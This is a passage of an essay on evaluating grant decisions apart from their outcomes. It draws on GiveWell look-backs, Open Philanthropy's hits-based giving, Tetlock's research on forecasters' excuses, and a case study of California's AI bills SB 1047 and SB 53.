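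A more expensive surprise came from chlorine dispensers, which let people treat drinking water where they collect it. GiveWell granted about $65 million for them in 2022, according to its *Looking Back to Give Better*, a written recap of the same event. The grantee installed roughly as many as planned, but the number of people using them was only about a third of GiveWell's estimate. GiveWell had known the habit would be hard to sustain and had assumed that about half of the people would use the dispensers. It had relied on the grantee's own monitoring, and the staff who collected the data seem not to have followed the written procedure. A separate study in Kenya then found much lower use. An independent survey before the grant would probably have revealed the problem and cost a small fraction of the $65 million.

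A weakness counts against a funder if a check available at the time would have exposed it and would have cost little compared with the grant. In policy work, the check may be a phone call to an official's staff.

Success can also come partly from luck. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) describes a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays Nigerian parents small sums to have their children vaccinated. GiveWell expected the grant to prevent 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, because the cost per child was about $20 instead of $40. Some of the saving came from running a larger programme efficiently, and some came from luck, because the Nigerian currency fell.

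GiveWell now expects the $5.5 million spent in the first two years of a grant for vitamin A supplements in Nigeria to prevent about 450 deaths instead of 2,200. The estimate fell because newer data suggest that fewer children lacked the vitamin than GiveWell had assumed, and that more would have received it anyway. Whether that was a mistake or bad luck depends on how easily GiveWell could have obtained better data in 2021.

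Look-backs can be wrong too. Twelve days after publishing its first two, GiveWell found that it had underestimated the effect of all its funding for New Incentives, putting it at about 27,000 deaths prevented instead of 45,000. In its review of the Tanzanian grants, GiveWell considers whether it would make them again "knowing what we know now". That is the right question for deciding what to fund next, but the answer doesn't show whether the grants were good bets when GiveWell made them.

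When there are few records of a decision, comparing it with similar bets can help. If five foundations each backed a similar bill in a different state and four passed, there is reason to question the fifth foundation's judgement. If all five failed, a shared cause is more likely than five separate misjudgements, though the foundations may all have made the same mistake. The most useful comparison, and the rarest, is with proposals the funder turned down, because if those did just as well with other funding, the funder's judgement added nothing.

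### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy has long argued that a grant can fail and still have been a good bet. In a 2016 essay, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organization, compared two grants of $1 million: one certain to prevent 500 early deaths, and another with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He considered them equally promising, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. He suspected that the best philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill.

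He concluded from this that a funder looking for hits shouldn't insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or the agreement of experts, because ideas that have these can usually find money elsewhere. Nor should it go out of its way to avoid controversy or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He thought it should even tolerate some risk of conflicts of interest and of relying on a closed circle of friends, since those friends may bring it the best ideas.

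A bad funder could say all of this too. If grants normally fail, no single failure counts against the funder. If good ideas look strange to outsiders, their criticism doesn't count either, and if the reasons are too complex to write down, nobody can check them. The historical examples don't settle the matter, because we remember the long shots that succeeded. Karnofsky acknowledged this but replied that his examples came from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists. But even a few philanthropists can make thousands of grants.

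His distinction between hits-based giving and arrogance was a better reply. A funder should state its doubts, work hard to understand the case against its ideas, and never deceive or coerce people. Open Philanthropy also aimed to publish the main arguments for and against a decision, the key premises behind it, and the process that led to it. A reviewer can check all of this even if the grant failed.

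She can also test whether the portfolio has any hits and whether they are big enough. If each grant has a 10% chance of success, the probability that 29 independent grants all fail is below 5%. *Hits or misses based giving*, a forum post, imagines 100 projects of which three or four succeed. If the projects cost the same, each success must be worth 25 to 33 times its cost for the portfolio to break even.

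For years, outsiders have asked for a count of hits. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 to anyone who would do a study. More recently, a commenter on GiveWell's look-backs suggested that Open Philanthropy could at least sort its old grants into four groups, from misses to home runs.

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has tightened its rules. Its *Hits-Based Giving*, which draws on the 2016 essay, says that grant investigators forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts over time. The funder suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. It won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. That rule might have excluded some early AI governance grants, since Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that he had no concrete list of intermediate goals.

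Coefficient Giving also names some disappointments, including one in a field close to AI governance. After Covid-19 it paid for advocacy for stronger pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed government funding never came. It accepts such failures as part of pursuing large benefits. That may be right, but a reader can't tell whether this was a good bet without knowing what odds the staff gave it and how their other bets at those odds turned out. Coefficient Giving could answer much of the criticism by publishing its forecasts for grants that have ended.

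### "We were almost right"

People who have lost a bet often say that they nearly won it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades collecting political forecasts from experts and revisiting them afterwards. *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* describes an early case from the 1980s, when American liberals feared that Ronald Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Nobody expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, but afterwards almost everyone felt vindicated. Conservatives, for example, decided that American pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

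In later studies, Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed often insisted they had been almost right. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power argued the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said only their timing was wrong, or blamed an event they considered unforeseeable. Experts whose forecasts had come true were much less interested in how things might have gone differently.

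The defence that a plan almost worked is sometimes correct. Quebec's separatists lost their 1995 referendum by about one percentage point, so an expert who had given them a 45% chance of winning had little to explain. A reviewer should give the defence more weight if there is independent evidence from the time of how close the plan came, such as a vote count or the previous day's odds on a forecasting site. It also helps if earlier signs of progress appeared on schedule and the final obstacle was unusual. A bill's sponsor falling ill on the morning of the vote would support the defence better than hard lobbying by opponents, which is routine. An organisation that wants credit for its narrow defeats should also be ready to list its narrow victories.

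A strategy that reaches the last step isn't always close to succeeding, because the last step may be the hard one. For example, legislators who expect the governor to veto a bill can vote for it to please its supporters.

### Judging the decision without the result

Reviewing a past decision requires a good record of it, and some critics doubt that AI safety funders keep one. Jason Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy failed to win their support, published some of the rejection emails. In its email, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas and said its lobbying record was better than expected but not strong enough. It also mentioned doubts about the group's "political aptitudes", but gave no scores or benchmarks. Longview Philanthropy's only stated reason was that it had more promising options. The Long-Term Future Fund scores applications from −5 to +5, but apparently has no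 written rules for assigning scores.

Green-Lowe spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, which scored applications using a written rubric with points for each criterion. He wants AI safety funders to use similar rubrics, but would let them depart from the total score if they explained why. One grantmaker objected that groups would try to raise their scores with useless activity, such as holding hundreds of worthless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe replied that funders can score the quality of meetings as well as the number.

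A rubric would leave a record and make it harder to favour friends, but it wouldn't show that the criteria predict success. Testing that would require comparing the scores with results years later, and Green-Lowe himself thinks AI governance provides very little feedback. A short email also doesn't prove that the internal file contains little. Longview says that its recommendations to donors include numerical predictions. If it also makes these for proposals it rejects, it could check whether the proposals it chose did better than those it rejected.

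If a foundation has kept a proper file on a grant, it can avoid outcome bias by having outsiders review the decision without telling them the result. It gives them everything its staff had on the day of the decision and nothing from later, then asks whether they would have made the grant and what chance of success they would have given it. The files should include successes as well as failures, so that reviewers don't assume every grant they see failed.

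The foundation could also give the same files to a second panel that knows the results. If the first panel rates a failed grant 7 out of 10 and the second rates it 4, knowing the result probably explains much of the difference, though that effect may not be entirely bias.

This method has limits. Staff who know the result may edit the file, so the foundation should seal a copy when it makes the grant. Reviewers from the foundation's circle may approve a grant because they share its assumptions. And anyone who follows AI policy would remember what happened to a famous bill when reading its file. For such a case, the foundation might disguise the details and ask someone who has run state campaigns on pollution or housing to review the file.

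### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, the most famous defeat in AI safety policy, would need to be judged that way. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of its sponsors. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if they broke the rules and a catastrophe followed. Both houses passed the bill comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings.

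Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. This law makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and liability for catastrophes. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

Supporters can argue that SB 1047 was a good bet that failed. Many of the leading AI companies are based in California, so a state law could have achieved much of what a federal law would, and the campaign cost little by comparison. Newsom vetoes roughly one in six of the bills that reach him, so someone who knew only that figure would have expected him to sign.

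Critics can answer that the bill's supporters could have seen that Newsom's signature was the step most likely to fail. He had warned against overregulating AI in May 2024, months before the final votes. Large technology companies opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The one-in-six figure includes hundreds of bills that nobody fought over, and legislators may have voted for this one expecting Newsom to stop it. The fight may also have provoked the industry, parts of which have since spent heavily on politics and pressed Congress to stop states from regulating AI. And if Newsom would have signed something like SB 53 in 2024, asking for more delayed such a law by a year.

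But a modest bill might not have passed in 2024. SB 1047 may have convinced Newsom that the issue wouldn't go away, and made a transparency law look moderate. This is also the best argument for calling SB 1047 a slow success, because its veto led to the experts' report that Wiener used in writing SB 53, and New York's governor presented her state's law as building on California's.

However, "right, but too early" is one of the excuses Tetlock heard from experts. The argument would be more convincing if the sponsors had written in 2024 that a veto could lead to a weaker law within two years. By 2025 several of the largest developers were already publishing safety policies voluntarily, so a law requiring them to might have passed without the fight over the earlier bill.

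Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose SB 1047 was worth 100 units if signed. If vetoed, it had a 30% chance of leading to a weaker law worth 25 units and a 20% chance of causing a backlash that cost 20. With a 40% chance of a signature,

expected value = 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (0.3 × 25 − 0.2 × 20) = 42.1 units

With a 5% chance, it falls to 8.3. If the sponsors could instead have proposed the weaker law in 2024 with a 60% chance of success, that would have been worth 0.6 × 25 = 15 units. On these figures, SB 1047 was the better choice if its chance of a signature was above about 12%.

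Events after the veto hardly affect this result, because at a 40% chance of a signature, the possibilities that follow a veto contribute only 2.1 of the 42.1 units. SB 53 may therefore justify a better view of the outcome, but it gives little reason to think better of the decision unless the sponsors expected a veto all along.

A 12% chance looks easy to defend in February 2024, and it still looks defensible in August. On the public evidence, then, SB 1047 seems more like a reasonable bet that failed and brought some later benefit than like a bad one. Several documents could overturn that judgement:

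- **The sponsors' and funders' estimates from 2024.** A memo that gave a 40% chance of a signature, based on conversations with Newsom's staff, would support the bet. If nobody had tried to find out what he would sign, that would count heavily against it.
- **Messages between Wiener's office and the governor's.** If Newsom's staff said in the spring that he would reject any bill with liability for catastrophes, the sponsors ignored a cheap and decisive check. If his staff helped to negotiate the amendments and he turned against the bill in September, the claim of a near miss is much stronger.
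- **The staff's advice to Newsom on whether to sign.** A recommendation to sign would also be good evidence of a near miss.
- **Early drafts of SB 53 and the experts' working papers.** These could show how much came from SB 1047, and whether Newsom's office had planned a law of this kind before the veto.

California's public records law largely exempts the governor's correspondence, so the second and third may stay closed for a long time. The sponsors and their funders could release their own estimates at any time.
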